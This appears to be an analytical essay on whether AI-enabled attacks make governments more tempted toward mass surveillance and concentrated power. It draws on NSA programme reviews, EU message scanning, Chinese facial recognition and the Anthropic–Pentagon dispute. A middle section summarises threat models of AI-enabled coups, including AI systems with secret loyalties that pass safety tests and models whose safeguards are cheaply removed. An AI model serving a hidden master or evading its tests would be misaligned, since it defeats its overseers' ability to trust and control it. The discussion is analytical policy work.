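Under the first programme, the NSA received nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. An official needed a reasonable suspicion that a number was connected with terrorism before searching for it. Analysts could then see the number's contacts, those people's contacts, and one step beyond. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would have reached just over a million numbers.

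The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which these records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also found that the records had not directly helped to discover an unknown plot or stop an attack. In seven of the 12 cases that the intelligence agencies had offered as successes, the records added or confirmed details, nearly always ones the FBI had found by other means. In the other five, they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link, which can save investigators from following false leads.

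The programme arguably identified an unknown suspect in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabaab. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI had investigated him once before. The board thought the FBI might well have found him again without the programme.

Section 702 did much better. According to PCLOB's July 2014 report, the programme provided the first information about previously unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 of the cases the board reviewed, and supported an existing investigation in about 20 more. Together, the cases led to well over 100 arrests. About 40 of the cases involved only people and plots outside the United States.

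The clearest comparison comes from a plot that investigators pursued using both programmes. In September 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted messages from an unknown person in the United States who urgently wanted advice about mixing explosives. The FBI identified him as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York, where he and others planned to bomb the subway. Zazi found out that the police were watching him, abandoned the plan and went home, where the FBI arrested him. The bulk telephone records provided a phone number that the FBI didn't have for an accomplice it already knew about.

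Section 702 worked here because the NSA already had a reason to watch the courier. The board describes the whole programme similarly. Agencies choose each target individually and collect only communications linked to that target's email address, phone number or other identifier. Surveillance of one suspect then leads to other suspects.

The comparison isn't a clean test of bulk collection, because the programmes collected different kinds of data. Section 702 gave analysts the text of Zazi's emails, while the telephone programme didn't record what callers said. A system that scanned every email in America might also have found Zazi, but it would have had to pick him out from everyone else who wrote about chemicals. The analysts watching the courier had only a short list of correspondents to consider.

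The board also relied heavily on cases that the agencies chose. Agencies have good reason to submit their best successes, so the weak results for telephone records are convincing. The strong results for Section 702 are less convincing, because a list of successes leaves out the targets who turned out not to matter. The programme had 89,138 targets in 2013, although many were of interest for reasons other than terrorism.

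### The newer evaluations

When PCLOB reviewed Section 702 again in 2023, it still judged that the country was safer with the programme, but it described significant FBI failures to follow the rules for searching the data. Analysts had sometimes found threats by searching for Americans' names, and the board saw particular value in searches that helped identify or warn victims of foreign hackers.

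The April 2026 report is even more favourable, crediting Section 702 with helping to stop an attack inspired by Islamic State on a major concert in Europe. In a 2023 case, the FBI disrupted a possibly imminent attack by an American citizen or resident who had researched critical infrastructure sites, less than a month after first identifying the suspect. Searches of Section 702 data helped the FBI keep up as the suspect changed messaging services. Foreign intelligence can therefore help against an attacker at home, provided the attacker's communications lead back to a foreign target.

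The 2026 report deserves less weight than the earlier ones because the board's staff wrote it and no quorum of members voted on it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) recounts that President Trump pushed the board's three Democrats to resign in 2025, leaving one Republican. Civil liberties groups have questioned the findings. The staff's examples could still be accurate, but no member with a different view was there to challenge them.

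Some of the report's most impressive figures also don't measure detection. For example, the NSA complied with its targeting rules at least 99.82 per cent of the time between June 2021 and November 2024, which shows that it seldom targeted people it was not allowed to watch. The figure doesn't show how many targets were dangerous, because a person can be a lawful target without having done anything wrong.

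PCLOB's staff also worry that safeguards may prevent useful searches. The government told them that FBI searches for Americans' data fell partly because of paperwork, tiredness with audits and fear of punishment for mistakes. Every such search now goes through one review beforehand and two audits afterwards. Some of the abandoned searches might have found a threat, but nobody can easily measure how many.

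The 2014 and 2023 reviews predate current AI, and the 2026 report's examples depend on intercepted messages and agency searches. All three are better evidence of which data is useful than of how well a current model could search it. A model might find patterns in telephone records that analysts missed, but it couldn't find conversations that the records don't contain.

A direct test of AI-assisted detection would mix the records of known plotters with those of millions of other people, remove everything investigators learned later, and see whom the system flagged. It would have to count the innocent people flagged as carefully as the plotters. An agency's list of disrupted attacks doesn't include how many innocent people were flagged.

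### Starting from a lead

Tips, ordinary investigations and chokepoint alerts avoid much of the false-alarm problem by starting with a smaller group. Suppose 30 of the 300 plotters need synthetic DNA, and suppliers have 300,000 customers. The suppliers' screening system, like the one that monitored the whole country, detects 99 per cent of plotters and falsely flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

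| | Central monitoring | Chokepoint alert |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 300 million | 300,000 |
| Plotters among them | 300 | 30 |
| Plotters found | 297 | About 30 |
| Innocent people flagged | 300,000 | 300 |
| Innocent people per plotter found | 1,010 | 10 |

The chokepoint produces a hundredth as many false alarms for each plotter found, because plotters make up a hundred times as large a share of the people checked there. But it misses the 270 plotters who don't order DNA. A government could catch some of them by adding other chokepoints, but a plotter who needs nothing unusual would get through them all.

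A tip can draw on personal knowledge of how a suspect normally behaves, which records lack. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, lived in a Montana cabin without electricity or a telephone, so electronic surveillance would have collected very little about him. After newspapers published his manifesto in 1995, his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing and went to the FBI. But the tip came 17 years after the first bomb, and it depended on Kaczynski wanting people to read his writing. Some attackers tell nobody, and some tips come from people who are mistaken, prejudiced or pursuing a grudge.

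Ordinary investigation works outwards from whatever lead the police already have. It can be very thorough, but also very labour-intensive. More than 100 agents from the FBI's Denver office alone worked on the Zazi case, an effort that would be impossible to repeat for each of 300,000 names. AI could help by translating messages, comparing records and clearing false leads faster, without monitoring anyone unconnected with the case.

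None of these methods would reliably find a foreign hacker who works alone with a model on a private computer. The first trace of that attack may be on the victim's own network, which the victim has a right to monitor. A hospital that records unusual logins can notice a break-in and disconnect the affected computers without knowing who the attacker is or where they live.

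## Whether the asymmetry makes surveillance more tempting to governments

Governments may want to watch everyone even though doing so would probably flag many innocent people and miss a lone hacker abroad. They choose policies partly for how cheap, quick and easy to order they are, and surveillance can be all three even when defence would prevent more harm.

### Four sources of temptation

AI is making surveillance cheaper. A model can now read a country's text messages for a small fraction of an intelligence budget, so a finance ministry has less reason to object. AI also lowers some of the costs of defending against cyberattacks, because it finds software flaws quickly, but a hospital whose old scanner can't be patched still has to buy a new one.

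Much of the surveillance capacity already exists in phone companies' records and police powers. A parliament could take only weeks to add computer crime to the permitted reasons for a search, while replacing old equipment in every water company would take years.

A single authority can order surveillance, whereas distributed defence needs millions of people and organisations to act. It can order restrictions on AI models just as easily, as the American government's order to Anthropic showed in June 2026. A government in a hurry might therefore restrict models instead of surveilling people.

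Finally, most of the burden of surveillance falls on people who didn't choose it. Companies have to store the data, their customers lose privacy, and an innocent suspect may lose her job. By contrast, the government pays for new hospital computers out of its own budget, although it can shift that cost too by ordering hospitals to improve their security without giving them any money.

Two of these temptations, the existing capacity and the ease of ordering its use, arise because monitoring capacity is concentrated. The other two would exist even if small actors had never become more dangerous.

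### A worked comparison

Suppose a government faces an election in a year and wants to reduce the damage from computer attacks over the next five years. It can extend an existing surveillance programme, or it can pay for better security in hospitals, schools and water companies.

| | Extend surveillance | Spread defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the government | $50 million | $400 million |
| Cost to companies and the public | $250 million | None |
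| Harm prevented in the first year | $60 million | None |
| Harm prevented over five years | $300 million | $1,200 million |
| Harm prevented per dollar of total cost | $1 | $3 |
| Harm prevented per dollar the government spends | $6 | $3 |

Defence prevents four times as much harm as surveillance in total, and three times as much per dollar when everyone's costs are counted. But when a government counts only its own spending, surveillance prevents twice as much harm per dollar as defence. Surveillance is also the only option that shows results before the election.

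If AI then cut the government's surveillance costs from $50 million to $5 million, the harm prevented per dollar of total cost would rise only from $1 to about $1.18, but the harm prevented per dollar of government spending would rise from $6 to $60. The policy would therefore become much more attractive to the treasury even though it was only slightly better for the country.

Defence also runs the risk that organisations won't cooperate. If only half of them used the new equipment properly, the programme would prevent $600 million of harm, or $1.50 for each dollar spent. That is still a better return than surveillance gives, but the minister responsible would have to explain why half the money had achieved nothing.

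A greater threat makes surveillance more tempting by adding urgency. A government facing heavy damage now will care more about the first year, when defence in this example achieves nothing. The size of the threat alone doesn't favour surveillance. If attacks doubled and each policy prevented twice as much harm, the policies would stay in the same order in the table.

### Gradual drift or a crash programme

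Bostrom describes two political routes to something like his Panopticon. One is gradual drift, in which information becomes easier to collect and analyse, and people allow this because it is convenient, until "just one more turn of the screw" would complete the system. For example, a national camera network could form without anyone deciding to build it if people buy doorbell cameras to watch for parcels, the police ask for the footage after a burglary, and the manufacturer later makes such requests automatic.

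The other route is a crash programme, in which a dangerous technology becomes so visible that frightened states rush to build universal surveillance. Bostrom adds that they might instead start jailing people in advance, perhaps whenever unreliable indicators suggest a more than 1 per cent chance that someone will try to destroy a city. If every prisoner were at that threshold, 99 in 100 would never have made the attempt.

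He thinks the will to act may never appear without clear evidence, such as several spectacular attacks. So the threats that lead to surveillance may not be the ones it handles best. Computer break-ins at hospitals and banks are frequent and visible, but the attacker is often abroad and out of reach. Someone who spends a year working on a pathogen is easier to catch in principle, but the public may see nothing to fear until it is too late.

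Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. In 2017, France ended the state of emergency it had declared in 2015, but it wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. Other powers do lapse, as the American "lone wolf" provision did in 2020.

### Whether fear raises support for surveillance

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans, in polls of about 1,500 people each, whether they worry more that anti-terrorism policies go too far in restricting civil liberties or don't go far enough in protecting the country.

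| Poll | Too far | Not far enough |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 47 per cent | 35 per cent |
| December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino | 28 per cent | 56 per cent |

The 21-point rise in "not far enough" is much too large to be sampling error. But the attacks may not explain all of it, because the 2013 poll came just after Edward Snowden's first leaks, when anger at the NSA was probably at its height.

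Trust in the government matters as well as fear. For *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), Davis and Silver surveyed 1,448 Americans in the months after the September 11 attacks. People who felt more threatened gave less support to civil liberties. Those who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for security, however threatened they felt. The survey can't prove that feeling threatened caused these opinions, since people who already favour strong policing may feel threatened more easily.

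An experiment avoids that problem and is closer to the present subject. In *Cyberattacks, Cyber Threats, and Attitudes toward Cybersecurity Policies*, Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,022 Israelis to groups, some of which saw simulated television reports of cyber attacks on national infrastructure. The reports increased support for strict cyber security rules by making people feel more threatened. But those who saw lethal attacks tended to favour making the government warn citizens about attacks, while those who saw non-lethal ones leaned towards more government oversight. People frightened by an attack may therefore want the government to act without wanting more surveillance.

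### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

If AI-enabled attacks are pushing governments towards surveillance, we would expect them to cite such attacks as the reason for some new measures that monitor the public. The table includes proposed measures as well as those in force.

| Measure | Main effect | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Makes AI developers disclose safety practices | Catastrophic risks from AI |
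| Britain's Crime and Policing Bill (introduced 2025) | Restricts models made to generate child abuse images | AI-enabled crime |
| American order on two Anthropic models (June 2026) | Restricts models | Use by foreign nationals |
| EU rules on message scanning (temporary since July 2026, permanent version proposed) | Watches people | Child sexual abuse |
| British AI security plans (October 2026) | Strengthens defences | AI-enabled attacks and AI systems that escape control |
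| American DNA screening policy (November 2026) | Watches buyers at a chokepoint | Misuse of synthetic DNA |
| House chairs' recommendations (November 2026) | Restricts models and strengthens defences | Dependence on China and AI-enabled attacks |
| Attempt to renew Section 702 (November 2026) | Watches people, mainly foreigners abroad | Foreign intelligence |
| NCSC and FBI warnings (November and December 2026) | Strengthens defences through advice | AI-enabled attacks |

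Several of these measures cite AI-enabled crime, but none of those involves surveillance of the general population. Message scanning and Section 702 surveillance affect large numbers of people, but the reasons for them predate the current threat. These cases come from only a few democracies and are not a representative sample. They suggest that governments find surveillance tempting, but not that small attackers with AI are the cause.

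The British bill comes closest to combining the two. It criminalizes possessing or distributing AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children. The government also wanted to let border officers make people unlock their phones if the officers reasonably suspect them of being a sexual risk to children. This is surveillance of particular suspects, and the government justified it mainly by citing abuse filmed abroad.

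### Scanning private messages in the European Union

The EU's proposed rules, which opponents call "Chat Control", are the strongest recent example of democracies trying to extend surveillance of ordinary people. In 2021 the EU let messaging companies search for child sexual abuse material under a temporary exception to its privacy rules. The latest extension exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Companies decide whether to scan, and their users have no choice. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo all do so.

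The European Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, want to make voluntary scanning permanent. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine countries want it to cover images already known to investigators, new images and grooming. Software can recognise a known image by comparing it with a list. To find new images or grooming, it has to interpret a picture or conversation, so it will make more mistakes.

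The European Parliament insists on monitoring only specific users, with a judge's permission, which would be much closer to an ordinary police investigation, as Rudl reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). By early December, negotiators were discussing a package that combined voluntary scanning with wider detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called it ridiculous to offer mass surveillance plus additional measures as a compromise between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

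Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the voluntary scheme, but Reuter reports that in a document leaked on 1 December, the Irish presidency of the Council proposed dropping their explicit protection. The German Bar Association fears that this would allow client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the sender's phone before encrypting it.

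Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), whose author has long campaigned against the plan. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December. Without a deal, the temporary rules continue until April 2028.

This case has most of the temptations in the invented example. The scanning systems already exist, one law covers the users of several huge companies, and the companies and their users bear most of the burden. The history also resembles Bostrom's gradual drift, since a temporary exception from 2021 is becoming permanent. But the arguments for the exception are about protecting children. Spain's representative, for example, mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish civil society groups had found on TikTok.

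AI-enabled crime could still become a reason to expand the system. Software that searches messages for grooming could also search them for signs of a planned cyber attack. A government that wanted this would have to change the law, but it wouldn't have to build a surveillance system from nothing.

### The House chairs and Chinese models

In the United States, the most detailed political response to open-weight models has been to restrict them. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese models after spending seven months looking into companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The House Select Committee on China announced the report in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

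They worry mainly about dependence. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. But in the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they also cite attacks that small actors could carry out. They say an American developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete software attacks by itself, at about the level of Mythos Preview. Anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

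They cite South Korea as an early warning. Over several days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese-made security testing tool and a DeepSeek model.

The report has 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, lists the main ones, which include:

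- building an American open-weight programme
- requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The chairs also want stronger defences and more sharing of threat information. None of these measures involves watching the public, although a bill of materials would let officials see which models companies use.

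Barring Chinese models from federal contracts would protect agencies from a hidden weakness in a supplier's model, but it would do little to stop someone like the South Korean attacker, who could still download the models. Controls on open-weight models would also miss attackers who use closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed models to plan attacks.

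Congress is also considering a milder approach, a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

### Britain and the case for defence

The British government responded to AI-enabled attacks mainly by strengthening defences. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that he wanted Britain to be one of the hardest countries to attack using AI. Officials will use leading models to look for weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Earlier trials helped to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses. The government is also considering rules for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses.

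The British approach includes central monitoring of computers rather than people. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a central vulnerability-checking service has helped cut the time taken to fix vulnerabilities from 50 days to eight, which leaves attackers less time to exploit them once the service has found them. A single authority can therefore order some kinds of defence quickly too, at least for computers that the government controls.

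Estonia went through something similar on a smaller scale in 2007, when it faced a national cyber attack. In June 2026, officials and outside experts there published a defence doctrine, *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues). It recommends deciding which services must never fail, setting security standards that the state can enforce, and telling the public promptly about attacks. The aim is to keep attacks from being decisive, since a small country can't prevent them all.

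The autumn attacks support this approach, since the NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. If an attacker gets in with a password that someone left online, removing the password solves the problem, whoever the attacker is. Martin reports that Richard Horne, who runs the agency, blamed weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". In another warning, *Cyber chief*, the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment. In Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, American experts similarly argue that established security controls can manage most of the risk.

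This is a strong argument about what governments should do, but it is weaker as a prediction of what they will do. Organisations have tolerated these weaknesses for years despite repeated advice, and a minister may lose patience with those organisations after a serious attack. The NCSC's job is to recommend better defences, so its advice is weak evidence of what the police or the interior ministry want. The advice also concerns computer attacks, so it offers no reassurance about an attack with a pathogen.

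### Laws that would settle the question

Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within 45 days of the September 11 attacks. Britain's NCSC has been seeing more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but by early December Britain had not responded with anything comparable. This is some evidence that expensive but mostly non-lethal attacks don't lead governments to expand surveillance rapidly. It doesn't show what would happen after an attack that killed thousands of people.

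Over the next few years, new laws could provide a better test:

| What happens | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Governments widen monitoring of the public because of AI-enabled attacks, most of all in the countries with the worst attacks | The claim is right |
| Surveillance grows just as much in countries with few attacks | Lower prices or other political aims are the main cause |
| Attacks get much worse, but new laws and money go mainly to defence or model restrictions | The claim is wrong, at least for attacks of that severity |

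Such a test would need to compare many countries. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, began a series on the growth of cyber and surveillance powers in November. Just Security's *Comparing National Trends in Cyber and Surveillance Expansion* (2026) introduces the series.

Official reasons are only part of the evidence, because a government may justify a law by citing child abuse and later use it against hackers, or cite AI-enabled attacks to get powers it has wanted for years. Comparing what officials asked for before the attacks with what they ask for afterwards would help. Congress will provide an early case if it takes up Section 702 again before collection under the existing approvals ends in March 2027. If supporters ask for the same powers and only add AI to their list of reasons, the attacks have probably changed the argument more than the policy. A request for new powers to watch Americans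 inside the United States, made because of the attacks, would be much better evidence that the asymmetry makes surveillance more tempting.

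## Whether surveillance capacity becomes concentrated power

Closer surveillance gives a government more control over its citizens only if it can act on what it learns and no one can stop it. AI could help with both. The best statistical evidence comes from China, where police forces bought facial recognition after local unrest. In the United States, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested whether a company can refuse to let the state use its AI for surveillance.

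### How watching people leads to controlling them

A government can use surveillance to find its opponents before they organise. This is easier than catching a lone attacker, because a movement needs many people who talk to one another. Suppose the police have a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing any one person, and that finding one member exposes the whole group. Over three months they would have a 14 per cent chance of finding a lone attacker, but a 95 per cent chance of finding a group of 20 organisers. A system that protected poorly against lone attackers could still work well against a trade union or an opposition party.

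AI could also reduce the number of people a government needs for repression. This danger led Amodei to rank democracies so high among the actors he fears. Suppose an illegal order takes 1,000 people to carry out, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone obeys is about 1 in 23,000. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. In reality people influence one another, so one refusal may encourage others, and a harsh punishment may deter them.

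AI surveillance may also be invisible to everyone except those who run it. Unlike a police officer at the door, a model in a data centre can read people's messages without their knowledge, and they can't challenge a search they don't know about. In Mali, the consultant who built the state's phone-monitoring platform had a check for a court order removed from one of its tools, and people had no way to notice when officers opened their files.

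Finally, the danger used to justify surveillance can also justify restricting access to advanced AI. If a model could help someone make a weapon, a government has a good reason to confine it to its own agencies and a few trusted companies. The government could then use the model to watch the public more closely, while journalists, courts and opposition parties could not use it to search thousands of official records for signs of abuse.

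Open-weight models limit this effect. If they continue to trail closed ones by several months, a government's advantage over everyone else will be short-lived. The spread of AI that helps attackers also makes a monopoly harder to keep. That protection could weaken if advanced models help to develop their successors, which Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* could widen the gap between the leading AI powers and their followers.

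### AI-enabled coups

A coup is the most extreme form of power concentration. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup.

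They identify three risk factors, and so far there is only limited evidence of each:

| Risk factor | How it could help someone seize power | What has happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty: AI workers or soldiers obey one leader | The leader no longer needs human supporters, who might refuse | Some Chinese police forces hired fewer people after buying AI, but rulers still rely on people for violent repression |
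| Secret loyalty: an AI system passes its safety tests but serves a hidden master | A company's chief could have one generation of AI build the loyalty into the next | The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having a back door into its models, then backed away from the claim |
| Exclusive access: only a few people can use the most capable AI | They can plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might stop them | Companies have kept their strongest models to themselves or to chosen partners, usually for months |

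Exclusive access has the closest connection to small attackers, because fear of them is a reason to restrict access to a model. Davidson and colleagues think senior officials could use this advantage to gain power gradually, until they were strong enough to stage a coup. Surveillance might help at every stage. Loyal AI systems inside a government could find and target political opponents, and after a coup AI could replace workers who went on strike.

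This argument is about what future systems would make possible. Nobody has staged such a coup, and no army can yet do without human soldiers. The first two risk factors depend on AI replacing most of the people a ruler now needs. The third could cause trouble earlier, since a small advantage in hacking or persuasion might be enough to win a close political struggle.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced models with several stakeholders. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

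Sharing a model makes a monopoly less likely but a leak more likely. If each institution had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the model in a year, sharing it among five would raise the chance of a leak from 2 per cent to about 10 per cent. That added risk could be worth accepting to let a legislature and independent auditors use the same tools as the executive. Publishing the model would carry a much greater risk of misuse.

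### Facial recognition and unrest in China

There is better evidence about whether AI helps an existing regime keep control. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China using three main sets of data:

- 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, from a global database of news reports
- nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms
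- daily records from 260 weather stations.

Police tend to buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI caused unrest. The weather offers a way round this problem, because it affects whether people protest but the police can't choose it. The method has three steps:

1. Use the weather, together with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China, to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have. (A prefecture is a local government area, usually a city and its surroundings.)
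2. Add up how much facial-recognition AI the local police had already bought.
3. Check whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had more AI.

Where police had one standard deviation (a measure of how widely places differ) more AI than average, the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. For example, weather that would normally add eight incidents of unrest would add about six. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combined measure cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

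The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Its 95 per cent interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

Unrest also led to more surveillance. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the following quarter. The estimate based on weather was larger, at more than a third of a standard deviation.

Within two years of winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had also released about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in China may therefore have helped pay for products that other governments could buy.

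A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the idea that AI reduces the number of people needed for routine surveillance, but it is much weaker evidence about how many would be needed to put down an uprising.

The main weakness of the study is that the police chose how much AI to buy, so forces with more AI might also have had better informants. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably isn't explained just by some local governments being more modern. Censorship could have hidden some incidents, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how politically sensitive they are.

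Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability comes mainly from AI. Their data also end before police could use current language models, which can read messages as well as recognise faces. The effect today could be larger, but we can't estimate how much larger from a study of facial recognition.

### Why control may still fail

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the opposite case, arguing that a ruler who uses AI to predict dissent has to choose between two kinds of mistake. Labeling people as risky on weak evidence catches more opponents but also harms and angers innocent people, while requiring strong evidence misses real threats. The paper calls this the "calibration dilemma" and gives three reasons why better AI won't remove it.

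First, real threats are rare, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones, as when the police monitor everyone to find terrorists. The problem is less severe for a ruler with broader targets. If 1 per cent of the population supported a banned movement, a system that was 99 per cent accurate would flag only about one innocent person for each supporter it caught. A ruler who mainly wants to frighten people may also accept many more false alarms than a court would.

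Second, people adapt to surveillance, and a model trained on last month's behaviour may not recognise their new tactics. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or meet in person. In Hong Kong, protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. During China's "White Paper" protests of November 2022, people held up blank sheets to express dissent without using any forbidden words.

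Third, officials manipulate the system. They may hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate it to look vigilant. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank customers red to keep them from travelling to a protest. This undermined trust in the codes and gave the central government false health data. But it should also alarm anyone worried about concentrated power, because officials used a system built for another purpose to stop a protest before it began.

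Anastasopoulos and Lian think these pressures cause repeated swings between tightening and loosening. China enforced strict Covid controls for nearly three years, then eased them sharply within weeks of the White Paper protests. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters. The protests helped change a policy, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

Iran is Anastasopoulos and Lian's strongest example. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras also failed to prevent huge protests in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. This is good evidence that rulers still need large numbers of armed people when surveillance fails.

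They accept that AI works well for some tasks, such as recognising a known person in a controlled setting, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human officers. They also think that people who believe they are being watched will censor themselves, even if nobody is watching. That fear can fade once people see the system make mistakes.

The evidence from China and Iran conflicts less than it seems to, because Beraja and colleagues measured local unrest and left out national events, while Anastasopoulos and Lian draw most of their examples from large protests. Facial recognition could help the police contain a dispute at one factory and still fail when people in dozens of cities protest at once. Even so, a ruler could benefit if fewer local disputes grew into national ones.

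### Similar weaknesses in democracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They included the number-plate readers of the American company Flock Safety and British police vans with live facial recognition. Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies. Instead, they found the same kinds of feature in both, in different combinations:

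- police use of data that the state had collected for administrative purposes
- gaps in the rules that left misuse unpunished
- users who ignored requirements for human oversight
- data that identified members of vulnerable groups.

Systems run centrally by security agencies and the military often escaped formal oversight. In fragmented systems, so many organisations shared responsibility that it was hard to hold any of them to account. Having hundreds of local police forces run a surveillance network instead of one ministry doesn't by itself make it safe.

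The comparison can't show how common these problems are, because Sania and colleagues chose systems that already fitted a framework for AI-enabled authoritarianism and relied on public information about secretive programmes. But the study is a useful warning against judging a surveillance system only by whether the country holds elections.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions on military use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what each side wanted:

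| | Anthropic | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Nearly all, except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful uses |
| Argument about surveillance | AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address | The law already sets the limits |
| Argument about weapons | Claude was not reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be | A supplier should have no veto over military decisions |

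The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and called such surveillance illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. Even if both sides oppose mass surveillance, the contract terms matter because the law leaves room for disagreement about what the phrase covers. For example, federal agencies believe they may buy Americans' location records without a warrant, so analysing millions of those records with AI could count as a lawful use.

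On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military.

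The label lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

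| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Blocked the government's wider ban while the case continued |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic |
| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one |

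In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three penalties she was reviewing. It had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could still reach into Claude after the military had installed it. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he declared it a risk.

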